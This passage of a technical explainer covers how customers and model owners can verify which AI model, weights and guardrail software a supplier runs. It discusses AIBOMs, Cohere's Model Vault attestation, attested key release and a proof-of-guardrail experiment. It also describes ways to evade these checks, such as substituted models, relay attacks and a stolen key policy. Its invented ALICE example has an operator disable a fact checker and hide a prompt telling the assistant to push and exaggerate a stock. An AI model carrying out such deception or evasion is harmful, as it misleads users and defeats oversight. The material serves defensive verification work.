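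The G7 list covers tools a little better. It mentions them in its infrastructure group, and its data flow entry includes external services and the protocols agents use to communicate. The working group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which it thought agents might make more relevant, but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy through other rules.

An agent's configuration can also change faster than its bill of materials is updated. CISA asks for a new bill of materials with every software version, but concedes that cloud services may change so often that these documents overwhelm the companies that write and receive them. A supplier that edits its agent's system prompt daily would face the same problem.

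### How full the inventories are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of an AIBOM one can fill from public information. They took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and generated an inventory for each with a tool from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The tool also gives each inventory a score out of 100:

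$$\text{score}=P\sum_{i=1}^{5}W_i\,\frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

Here category $i$ has $n_i$ fields, of which $f_i$ are present, and its weight is $W_i$. The factor $P$ lowers the score if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
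| Name, version, licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

The points add up to 57 before penalties, which lower the score to 54. Even that is probably generous, because every inventory earned the first 20 points for entries that the tool fills in automatically, such as the format's name and a serial number. Nearly every inventory also had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. The inventories named a training dataset for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%.

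Some of the gaps more likely come from the tool than from missing documentation. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty for all 97,940 models, although plenty of model cards on Hugging Face discuss intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields appear. The results therefore reflect both what publishers documented and what the tool could extract. They also don't show how many publishers issue inventories, because the researchers generated all the inventories themselves.

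Even a high score would be of little use to the purchasing agent, because the fields in the study don't include a hash of the weights, and the score measures whether a field is present, not whether its content is true. A signature doesn't show that the content is true either. CISA treats an inventory's accuracy and completeness as separate from its signature, and suggests that recipients use other sources, such as tools that analyse the finished program, to find components the author left out. These tools can find an unlisted library, but they have no obvious way to tell which data trained a model.

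The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats each signed statement as a claim and leaves the customer to decide whose claims to trust. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, which anyone with the files can check. A provenance claim describes where the model came from, and the signer can be wrong or lie about it. For instance, a supplier could sign a statement that it fine-tuned its model from Llama 3.1 when it had started from something else. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the IETF, complains that SPDX and CycloneDX record such lineage without any cryptographic verification.

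One remedy is to record the facts during training. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a system that does this by producing a signed inventory with hashes and details of the environment. The customer then has to trust whoever runs the training platform, who may have less reason to lie than the model's publisher.

### From signed files to a running server

The supplier can send a genuine signature file and an accurate AIBOM while running a much smaller model, just as it could send a copied hash. The purchasing agent can't access the supplier's disk, so it can verify only a copy that it downloads itself from the catalogue.

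So Google's claim holds only for someone who controls the machine and verifies the files that the application then loads. An honest supplier can do this routinely. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks a model's signature when it is deployed on Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers. The add-on can protect the supplier from a corrupted download or an intruder who swaps the files before deployment. But the purchasing agent must rely on the supplier's word that the add-on is running.

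The purchasing agent can still use a signed manifest as a source of reference values for the model files, because the manifest comes from the publisher and not from the supplier. If a hardware-signed report contains the hash of a weight file on the supplier's server, the purchasing agent can look for the same hash in the manifest. This works only if the report and the manifest hash the same thing. OMS normally lists one hash per file, so a report with a single hash for an entire disk matches none of them, even if the disk holds the right model. To check such a report, the purchasing agent would need someone it trusts to rebuild the disk from the signed files and publish its hash.

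## Attesting a model server step by step: Cohere's Model Vault

To compare a signed manifest with a running server, a customer needs a hardware-signed report from that server. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, runs a dedicated model server for each customer of its Model Vault service, and the encrypted version of the service provides these reports. That version is in beta and runs Cohere's own models and open ones such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each on one NVIDIA H100 GPU attached to an AMD or Intel processor.

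According to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*, customers can verify "exactly what's running" before they send any data. But the product's main purpose is privacy. Cohere wants to show that neither its staff nor the cloud company can read a customer's prompts, which is probably why its documentation covers the operating system in detail and the model hardly at all.

### Starting the virtual machine

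A model server starts in stages, and different components measure each stage. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* gives a simplified account of attestation, in which the chip hashes every bit of memory that the application uses.

Before any code runs in the confidential virtual machine, the processor hashes what it has loaded there. This hash is called the launch measurement, and software inside the machine can't alter it because the processor takes it first. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential virtual machines on Kubernetes, a single hash covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial files and the programs that run on top.

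Cohere's AMD servers run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the launch measurement covers much less. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes it as a hash of Azure's paravisor, a layer of firmware beneath the guest operating system that provides a virtual TPM. The AMD chip signs this hash together with data that identifies the virtual TPM's keys. The virtual TPM records measurements of everything that starts afterwards in its registers, and signs them with those keys. The customer relies on the paravisor for these later measurements, because AMD's signature doesn't cover them.

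This fits poorly with Cohere's *Security Model*, which lists the cloud provider among the parties that the customer doesn't have to trust. The customer still relies on Microsoft's firmware to report the register values, even if Microsoft's administrators have no access. Cohere concedes that some firmware and virtual devices from chip makers and cloud platforms are closed source, and these seem to include the paravisor. A customer can confirm the version of such a component but can't inspect it.

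On Intel servers, the processor and its TDX firmware keep the registers without a virtual TPM. The table shows how Cohere describes the registers on both platforms.

| What starts or applies | AMD on Azure | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| First code in the virtual machine | Launch measurement (paravisor) | MRTD and RTMR0 (virtual firmware and its settings) |
| Kernel, start-up files and boot settings | PCR4, PCR9 and PCR11 | RTMR1 and RTMR2 |
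| Disk partitions | PCR5 | No separate entry |
| Container rules, inference software and settings | PCR8 | RTMR3 |

### Adding to a register

After launch, the registers follow the extension rule from the first section, $\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{item})$, where the item is a component's hash. In a toy version with two-digit numbers, let $H$ join the two numbers, square the result, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the machine records a boot program (12), a kernel (34) and the boot settings (56).

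| Item | Joined with the old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Boot program, 12 | 0012 | 47 |
| Kernel, 34 | 4734 | 70 |
| Boot settings, 56 | 7056 | 43 |

A customer who knows the three items and their order can do the same sums and expect 43. If someone alters the kernel so that its hash becomes 35, the register goes from 47 to 33 and ends at 66. If the right kernel and settings enter in the wrong order, the register ends at 35.

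Once the altered kernel runs, it controls the machine and can record more items. In the toy version, it could record a made-up item, 21, to bring 66 back to 43. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such an item, so malicious software can't erase the entry that the previous component made before starting it.

### From the kernel to the containers

The operating system's files are too large to hash conveniently at every start, so Cohere uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a read-only disk against a hash tree. For example, a 40-gigabyte disk splits into about 9.8 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, each with a 32-byte hash. A block holds 128 hashes, so the hashes fill 76,294 more blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 597 blocks, the next level takes 5, and the last takes 1. The hash of that last block is the root hash, which depends on every byte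 of the disk.

When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree upwards, which takes at most five hashes. If someone has changed the block, the read fails. The kernel's command line includes the root hash, and PCR9 records that command line. A customer who checks PCR9 therefore also checks the whole disk, as long as the kernel enforces the tree. Other registers cover the kernel itself.

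The inference software runs in containers. Cohere manages them with Kata, a system that runs containers inside a virtual machine. A policy lists the images, containers and processes that Kata may start, and PCR8 records the configuration data that contains this policy. The customer can therefore use PCR8 to check the policy, but relies on the measured Kata software to enforce it.

### Measuring the weights

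Weights can enter this record in two ways. A measured program can hash each weight file before loading it, then either extend a register with the hash or refuse any file that isn't on a measured list. This gives one hash per file, which a customer could look up in the publisher's signed manifest. But the program has to read every file in full before the model can start.

Alternatively, the server can keep the weights on a read-only disk with a hash tree and put the root hash somewhere a register covers. The kernel then checks the weights as the server reads them. But the root hash covers the whole disk, so it doesn't match the per-file hashes in a publisher's manifest.

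Cohere doesn't document which method it uses. *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that any change to the vault image, model or configuration changes the measurements. If so, the weights are presumably on the measured disk, in a container image that the policy identifies by its hash, or on a separate disk. But the register descriptions don't mention weights, and the documentation doesn't explain how to find the hash of a particular weight file, so a customer can check the registers but has to trust Cohere that they cover the model.

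### The GPU's separate report

The weights end up in the memory of the GPU, which signs a report of its own. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each H100 during manufacture and destroys all other copies. In a white paper on the H100, NVIDIA describes the procedure roughly like this:

1. The checking software sends the GPU a nonce of at least 128 bits.
2. The GPU returns its measurements and the nonce, signed with an attestation key that it generates at every full reset. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
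3. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and checks that nobody has revoked them.
4. The service looks up the reference values for that GPU model and driver version, compares them with the report, and signs the result.

NVIDIA makes the chip, supplies the reference values and usually decides whether the chip's measurements match them. A customer can run this comparison locally, but Intel (2026) notes that its own local version still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. The system is also hard for outsiders to examine. NVIDIA has published no full specification, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how the system works from scattered documents and experiments.

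NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its service for reference values lists measurements of the hardware configuration, the firmware, the GPU's state during start-up and operation, and the driver's microcode, but not of model weights. The GPU section of Intel's sample token gives the driver version and shows that debugging is off, but it also has no field for a model. A GPU should therefore pass attestation even with a substitute model in its memory, so any check of the weights has to happen in the virtual machine before they reach the GPU.

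After that check, the weights still have to cross a connection that the server's owner could tamper with. To protect it, the driver in the virtual machine first carries out a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GPU's firmware, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). This exchange lets two parties agree on a secret key even if others read their messages. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, the GPU signs its firmware measurement together with its values for the exchange. The driver can therefore verify that it shares the key with the GPU whose report it checked.

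An H100 can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the driver encrypts the weights and copies them to a shared area. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them. Each transfer includes an authentication tag. If the server's owner changed a weight in transit, the tag would no longer match and the transfer would fail.

The customer also needs to know that the two reports describe the same server. Otherwise an operator could combine a good processor report from one machine with a good GPU report from another. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report into a data field of the Intel report, so that a single signature covers both. Kostal's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026) drafts a standard format for the verifier's results. Under this profile, a customer should release secrets only if the verifier has found every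 component trustworthy and tied to the others.

Cohere says that its evidence covers both chips, but doesn't explain what ties the reports together. The customer probably relies on the measured software in the virtual machine to pass on the report from the GPU it actually uses. That seems reasonable if the software can be trusted, but it's another reason to find out what the software does.

### Checking the report before sending a prompt

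When the virtual machine starts, it generates a pair of keys for the customer's traffic. The private key stays in protected memory, and the signed evidence includes the public key. (According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the public key is in the report's data field, but on Azure that field identifies the virtual TPM's keys, so there the TPM's signature presumably covers the traffic key.) The customer encrypts each prompt with the public key, and Cohere's load balancer forwards the encrypted prompt but cannot read it.

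A small program on the customer's side, which Cohere calls the OHTTP proxy, does the checking and the encryption. The procedure depends on the processor:

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the processor's evidence | The proxy, on the customer's machine | Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online service |
| Who checks the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA's service, at Intel's request |
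| How the customer knows the evidence is recent | The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the traffic key | Intel's signed token expires after a few minutes |
| Where the expected values are | In a signed release that the proxy downloads from Cohere's public repository | In a policy registered with Intel, which Cohere also publishes |
| What a third party can check later | Nothing, because a temporary key in the proxy signs the result | Intel's signature on the token |

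The AMD path follows the background-check model, and the Intel path follows the passport model. On both paths, the proxy does not send the prompt if a check fails. On the Intel path, however, outdated processor firmware triggers only a warning, and Cohere leaves it to the customer to review the known security problems.

A customer who checks AMD evidence locally doesn't need an outside service to verify the processor. But Cohere also wrote the proxy, so a customer who doubts Cohere's word about the server has the same reason to examine the proxy. Cohere says the proxy's source code is open for inspection. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* advises customers to specify which version they download, because the default download always fetches the newest release.

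Intel also offers a check of its own service, called Faithful Verification. A customer submits a token and receives evidence that the programs that issued it ran unmodified inside Intel's SGX enclaves. This would expose a rogue employee who had altered the service, but the customer still has to trust Intel's chips.

Two other options are more convenient but protect the customer less. Cohere can host the proxy itself for demonstrations, but then the customer has to trust Cohere with the check. The Model Vault app also shows a green shield next to each verified server, but nothing connects that display to the server that handles a particular prompt.

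A large deployment may have several virtual machines behind one address. Each shares its traffic keys only with machines that have passed the same attestation, so any of them can decrypt a prompt. The customer may then check one machine and get an answer from another, and has to rely on the first having checked the second properly. Cohere's Python version of the proxy reduces this problem by giving the customer's program a certificate with every response that attests to the environment that served it.

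### Where the expected values come from

AMD and Intel vouch for their processors and NVIDIA vouches for its GPUs, but Cohere supplies the expected measurements of the vault's software. If the actual measurements match, that shows only that Cohere approved this version of the software. The approved version might still keep copies of prompts or load a cheaper model at busy times.

Published source code helps only if an outsider can connect it to the hash. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler inserts the date or the build downloads a newer library. An auditor who got a different hash couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a date or a hidden function. With a reproducible build, the same source always produces an identical file. The auditor can then build the image, work out the register values with the extension rule, and compare them with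 Cohere's policy. Other customers can use the result without repeating the work.

Cohere's documentation describes the vault image, the container policy and the workload as open source and reproducibly built. But Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported in September that Cohere still planned to make the full serving stack open source. Cohere may have published the rest since then, or its documentation may describe a release that is not yet complete. Until an outsider rebuilds the image and gets the same measurements, the customer has to trust Cohere about what the approved software does.

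Some services instead offer evidence of how an image was built. Tinfoil, which runs software in attested enclaves, shows users how to download an image, hash it, and look up a signed statement for that hash on GitHub. The signature shows that the release process of a particular GitHub repository produced the image, and the statement contains the expected register values. Users don't have to rebuild the image, but they have to trust GitHub's build servers. Phala similarly tells users to compare the repository and code version named in an attestation with source code they trust.

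This makes the build machine a target, because an intruder there could add code that isn't in the repository. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) therefore recommends isolating the build and checking the machine for tampering before the build starts.

Cohere's policy releases have some value even without the source code. Each has a Sigstore signature and an entry in a public log, and on the AMD path the proxy installs only releases with a valid signature. If Cohere approved a special version of the software for one customer, it would have to leave a public trace, though someone would still have to notice the extra release and ask what it was for.

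### When the weights are secret

When weights are secret, only those who have them can supply a reference value for them. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how this can work when a model's owner runs it on someone else's servers. The owner builds and signs the software image and encrypts the weights. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator of the servers then register the reference values for the virtual machine, the image and the GPU. Because the owner built the image, it can check the image's reference value and so be confident that the right software is handling its weights.

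A customer who only sends prompts to such a model has no copy of the weights to hash. The same applies to any of Cohere's own models whose weights it keeps private. If the owner published a hash of the weights, customers could still confirm that they all get the same model, or that it hasn't changed since they tested it. But they would have to trust the owner about which model it is.

A customer could verify more for an open model such as gpt-oss-20b, because anyone can download its files from OpenAI and hash them. If Cohere explained how it packages those files and where their hash enters the evidence, an outsider could confirm, without relying on Cohere, that the server holds OpenAI's weights.

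### Model version, precision and system prompt

Cohere's *Supported Models* lists the available model families and refers to a catalogue for individual models. It gives no weight hashes and doesn't mention numerical precision. The customer names a model in a readable header of every request so that the load balancer can route the request, but this only tells the server which model the customer wants.

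| Claim | What the customer can check | What the customer has to take from Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chips are genuine, debugging is off and the GPU is in confidential mode | Very little, though the customer relies on the chip makers |
| Operating system and container rules | They match a release that Cohere signed | What the software does, until someone rebuilds it from source |
| Model version | The measurements match an approved release | Which weights belong to that release |
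| Precision | Nothing directly | How many bits store each weight, and whether the software quantizes them while loading |
| System prompt | The prompt that the customer sends | Whether the server adds text of its own |

If Cohere replaced a model's 16-bit files with 8-bit ones, the measurements should change, according to Cohere's account of what they cover. The customer's proxy would reject the server until Cohere published a new release. A customer who watched the releases would know that something had changed, but couldn't tell from the new hash that it was the precision. The statistical tests described earlier might not detect the change either, since they mostly miss 8-bit copies.

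Cohere's direct customers have less reason to worry about the system prompt, because they write their own and send it with the conversation. Cohere doesn't mention adding another. A model's chat template could still contain extra instructions. If the measurements cover the template, a match would show only that it was the approved one.

The purchasing agent from the earlier example is in a weaker position, because the supplier is Cohere's customer and the supplier's proxy does the checking. On the AMD path, the proxy signs its result with a temporary key on the supplier's own machine, and Cohere's *Compliance* says a third party can't verify that result afterwards. On the Intel path, the supplier could forward Intel's token, and the purchasing agent could check the signature and the policy's hash. That would show that a vault with approved software was running a few minutes ago, but the supplier's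 agent may have used a different model to write its offer. That agent's prompt and scaffold would also usually run outside the vault, so these measurements wouldn't cover them.

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt that ties a model's identity to a single inference. A supplier could send one with each offer, though the purchasing agent would still need a trustworthy source for the model's expected identity.

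## Encrypted weights that only approved software can open

Cohere's customers can check a server's software but have to trust Cohere about which weights the server loaded. A model's owner can instead encrypt the weights and control who gets the key. In attested key release, a key service releases the key only if the server's attestation report satisfies a policy. A server with unapproved software can store the encrypted weights but can't run them.

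Model owners want weights encrypted this way when a model has to run on machines they don't control. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that spends millions of dollars training a specialised model and licenses it to a customer. If the customer received unencrypted files, it could copy them and bypass the company.

Suppose the supplier in the earlier example now uses a licensed model of this kind. The purchasing agent sees neither the key nor the report, but it might still reason that if only approved software can open these weights, an answer from this model must have come from approved software.

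### The exchange, message by message

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, has published a protocol for the exchange. As the *KBS attestation protocol* and slides by Ortiz describe it, the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The server starts its software in a confidential virtual machine and asks the key service to open a session.
2. The key service replies with a nonce and a session identifier.
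3. The software creates a temporary pair of keys in protected memory. It obtains a hardware report tied to the nonce and the public key, and sends these to the key service.
4. A verifier checks the report's signatures, compares the measurements with reference values, and puts its findings in a signed token for the server.
5. The server presents the token and asks for the key to a particular model.
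6. The key service consults a second policy, which sets out what a server must have proved to receive that key. If the server qualifies, the service encrypts the model's key with the server's temporary public key and sends it.
7. The software recovers the model's key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Kvant Cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) points out that whether the software should receive the key depends on the reference values and the two policies as well as the report.

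The temporary public key prevents a relay attack. Suppose the supplier runs the approved software on one machine and an altered version on another. The altered version could forward the first machine's report, but it couldn't read the reply, because the key service would have encrypted it with the first machine's public key. If the supplier substituted its own public key, the key would no longer match the report.

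Amazon's cloud offers a simple version of this for Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines. In a sample policy from AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, the key service decrypts data only if the hash of the enclave's image matches the one in the policy. According to AWS, the service leaves the plaintext field of its reply empty and returns the data encrypted so that only the enclave can open it.

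A policy can only require what the evidence covers. Confidential AI, which develops the c8s system, found that two containers on one machine produced the same report because the hardware had taken its measurements before either started. The company had to add a separate way to identify containers, and its key service now rejects a container that runs the right image with different start-up arguments. This check could matter to customers as well as owners, since serving software often takes settings such as numerical precision as arguments.

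### Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a reference design for a service that can protect both customers' data and the model's weights. The design assumes that the model owner, the customer who supplies the data, and the provider that runs the servers do not trust one another.

The design requires that only the customer and the model can read or alter the inputs and outputs. Only the inference service may read the weights, not even the host machine's operating system. The owner of the weights must also be able to confirm that the program opening them is the one it authorised, and to audit what that program does with them.

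The customer's equivalent check is optional. The paper calls it beneficial and says that customers who skip it have to trust the model owner. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) cites the paper in support of mutual attestation, in which owner and customer each verify the server, although the paper doesn't require both checks. A service may even protect only the weights, in which case the provider decrypts the customer's prompts before passing them to the TEE. The supplier could then truthfully say that its model runs under attested key release while its cloud company reads every message from the purchasing agent.

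The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader. It contains no secrets and no particular model, and fetches encrypted weights and a key after it starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see this as an advantage, because one audited program can serve many models and rarely needs to change. But a customer can't identify the model from the loader's measurement alone, because the measurement is the same whichever model the loader opens. The key service's records show which key it released, but that establishes only which weights the loader was able to open.

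#### Accelerators

The weights also have to reach the GPU or other accelerator without leaving protection, and the design depends on what the chip can do.

- If the accelerator has a TEE of its own, it can obtain the key itself. The host then passes along encrypted data that it can't read, and needs no TEE.
- Some accelerators with built-in protection, like the H100 in Cohere's service, also need a TEE on the processor to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again.
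- An accelerator without such protection can become an extension of the processor's TEE. Hardware rules can block everyone else's access to it, or the whole virtual machine can count as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this is "not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted and some side-channel attacks may succeed.

The paper doesn't cover the connections between accelerators, which are an important part of the problem for models too large for a single chip.

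#### Who can change the policy

The place where the key service runs largely determines who could get around it.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may support attestation already | The provider, or an intruder in the owner's cloud account, could get the weights decrypted |
| A machine that the owner controls | The cloud provider can't edit the policy | The owner has to build a secure key service and protect its connection to the server |
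| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, especially if the TEE has no permanent storage |

In the paper's example of the first option, an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights, and edits the key policy to give himself access. He doesn't need to attack any enclave. The default policy doesn't prevent this, because AWS grants the owner's account full access, including decryption, to any key created without a written policy.

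Pattern Labs and Anthropic link the third option to a RAND report on protecting weights, which defines five security levels. The top two levels, which are for models with dangerous capabilities, require a key that the TEE generates and keeps.

For any of the three, the paper recommends logging every use of the key. An owner with a particularly risky model could also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

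#### The limits it states

The design protects weights only during inference. The weights normally exist unencrypted when training ends, and an insecure backup from that stage would defeat the later protection. The owner can destroy the unencrypted copies or train the model inside a TEE, but the paper does not work out the details of either.

If the owner retires a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the policy, an attacker can still run it, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. A policy that accepts a loader in debug mode is about as bad, since someone can then inspect the loader's memory.

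The paper also rules out homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, as too immature for AI inference. The technology has since matured a little, and Belfort's Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts at two tokens per second, according to De Poorter's *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026). But Bel-0 hides the customer's data from the provider, which is a different task from hiding the weights.

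### Weight Custody Manifest

In Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design, the key service holds the policy. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a draft standard in September 2026 that attaches the policy to the model. The standard's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software, and specifies what evidence the server's hardware must provide. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest, which can also refer to an OpenSSF signature on the model files.

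OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The exchange resembles the one above, with a single-use nonce and a reply that only the attested server can read. The key service also stores the identity of the manifest it accepts. Otherwise, a customer could write a permissive manifest, sign it with its own keys, and present it with valid signatures.

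Siddique ran the public example, which makes two requests under one manifest. The first request reported the approved measurement, and the key service released the key. The second reported a different measurement, representing modified serving software, and the service refused because that measurement wasn't on the accepted list. The service doesn't measure how serious a modification is, so even a harmless update would be refused until the builder and custodian approved it.

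The example uses no real chip. It builds synthetic evidence in software, releases a placeholder instead of a key, and loads no model. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, adds that the key service and the server it checks are parts of one ordinary Python program. The standard's 91 test cases also pass, but they use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. So outsiders can confirm the decision logic, much as they could with Sokolov's simulated TPM, but not that the weights stay secret. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds, which would be better evidence, though this is the company's own account.

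Under WCM, permission to use the weights also expires. The server has to renew it at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe the key from memory. The builder can therefore withdraw an approved version, which is harder if a server keeps its key indefinitely. But the server's own software has to wipe the key, and it needs a clock that the server's operator can't turn back. Siddique acknowledges that marking a key as wiped in the Python code doesn't prove that it has left the memory. He also warns that approved software may contain a function for exporting the weights, which attestation doesn't remove.

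### What a working answer shows

The purchasing agent's inference holds only if the answer comes from the licensed model, the supplier has no other way of getting such an answer, and the approved software has the property the agent cares about, such as the safety filter.

The first link needs a separate test, because a substitute model can also write a plausible offer. Statistical tests like AgentProv can help if the owner sells the same model through an official API, which serves as the reference. But that API also weakens the second link, because the supplier could forward the purchasing agent's messages to it and return genuine answers without running the approved software.

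Bayes' rule shows how much depends on such alternatives. Let $A$ mean that approved software on the supplier's server produced the answer, and $W$ that the answer recognisably comes from the licensed model. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid W)}{P(\text{not }A\mid W)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(W\mid A)}{P(W\mid \text{not }A)}.$$

Suppose the purchasing agent starts at even odds and approved software always gives a recognisable answer. If a supplier without that software could produce one only 5% of the time, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%. If it could do so half the time, they rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. (These figures are invented, and the purchasing agent would have little basis for choosing its own.)

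A leaked key or an unencrypted copy raises the second probability, usually without the customer's knowledge. The owner can't undo a leak by tightening the policy, because the old key still opens every copy of the weights encrypted with it. An attacker may have stolen encrypted copies years earlier and kept them in case the key leaked. Forged evidence also raises this probability, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has extracted the chip's key.

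When a policy admits several versions of the serving software, a working answer doesn't show which one is running, because all of them can open the weights. If the owner has approved four equally likely versions, one of them without the filter, the 95% chance that approved software is running becomes about a 71% chance that software with the filter is running. Some policies don't have a fixed list of versions. AWS lets an owner admit every enclave image signed with a particular certificate, which makes updates easy but means that the set of approved versions can grow at any time.

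### Who benefits

Siddique told Pogorelec that WCM "protects the model from the customer", and the older design also puts the owner's needs first. The owner's interest still gives the purchasing agent some protection. A supplier might be willing to lie about its software, but an owner who fears theft has good reason to keep the key away from unknown programs. Customers may want more than that, since an owner could approve software that stores prompts or quantizes the weights, as long as it never leaks the weights.

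A customer would therefore need to read the policy, learn what each approved measurement stands for, and know that nobody can change the policy unnoticed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the loader's source code and check that the compiled program matches it, for instance with the reproducible builds described earlier.

Amazon's key service records the enclave's measurement with each request, but in a log that belongs to the cloud account. The account's owner can check the log for signs of theft, but the purchasing agent can see it only if the owner shares it. A published log could show whether the supplier's server had requested and received the key, when it did, and which version it was running. To confirm that a particular answer came from that server, the purchasing agent would still have to check the server's report and encrypt its messages to that server,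 as Cohere's proxy does.

DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, describes a case in which an outsider can check which model is running. A hospital runs a vendor's model on patients' scans inside a TEE, and a regulator wants to know that the hospital uses only the version cleared for medical use. The attestation includes the model's hash, which the regulator compares with the hash of the cleared version. The vendor can keep the weights secret because the regulator needs only their hash.

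## Attesting an agent's software: the proof-of-guardrail experiment

The regulator in the hospital example needs only one hash because it asks about one model. An agent's answers also depend on its scaffold, where the supplier in the earlier example claims to run a safety filter, or guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California tested whether an operator can prove that a guardrail checked a particular answer while keeping the rest of the agent secret.

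Jin and colleagues use an invented company, ALICE, to illustrate the problem on their project page. ALICE advertises a finance assistant with fact-checked answers, but it has switched off the fact checker and used a hidden system prompt to instruct the assistant to encourage people to buy ALICE stock, exaggerating its prospects if necessary. Customers see only the advertisement and the answers.

### How the enclave signs an answer

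The team used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans, uses tools and answers messages for its owner, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. It ran in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and the procedure went like this:

1. The developer builds an enclave image from public source code. It contains a small Linux system, the guardrail, and a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's traffic. Amazon's system hashes the image when the enclave starts, which gives the measurement $m$.
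2. The developer then loads the private part of the agent, such as its system prompt. The measurement doesn't cover this part.
3. The wrapper is the agent's only route to the language model. It applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. When the agent has answered message $x$ with response $r$, the enclave obtains an attestation document signed with Amazon's key. The document contains $m$ and a hash of the exchange, $d=H(x,r)$.
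5. The user checks the signature, compares $m$ with the expected value for the public code, and hashes the message and response to check $d$.

The measurement identifies the program, and anyone can read its source code to confirm that it runs the guardrail before signing. If all three checks succeed, the guardrail ran on this response, and the user has learned nothing about the private part.

The user can compute the expected value by building the image from source, or get it from the developer. The project page lists a value that begins 998908e2, while a sample conversation in the paper shows one that begins 5760ec66. The two values probably come from different versions of the code, but a user who compared them would have to treat the check as failed.

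The team also connected the agent to the messaging service Telegram, where users can ask it to attest an answer. This version signs a hash of the response but not the user's message, so a dishonest operator could show a genuine signed "No" under a question that the agent never received. The agent also adds a short summary to the chat, including the line "tee_verified: true", which any program could output. The evidence is in the full document, which the wrapper inserts when the user sends a command.

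### Tamper tests, delay and price

Jin and colleagues tried three kinds of tampering, and the checks caught every attempt.

| What they changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the attestation document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of the exchange | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and signatures should catch all of these changes, so the results mainly show that the team connected the parts correctly. None of the tests used a private agent designed to bypass the guardrail.

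The enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower, which the team attributes to encryption and the proxies that carry network traffic in and out.

| Step | Without the enclave | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Generating a response (safety test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
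| Generating a response (fact test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation document took 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave added about five seconds to a fact-checked answer. Without the enclave, the fact check alone took 16 seconds.
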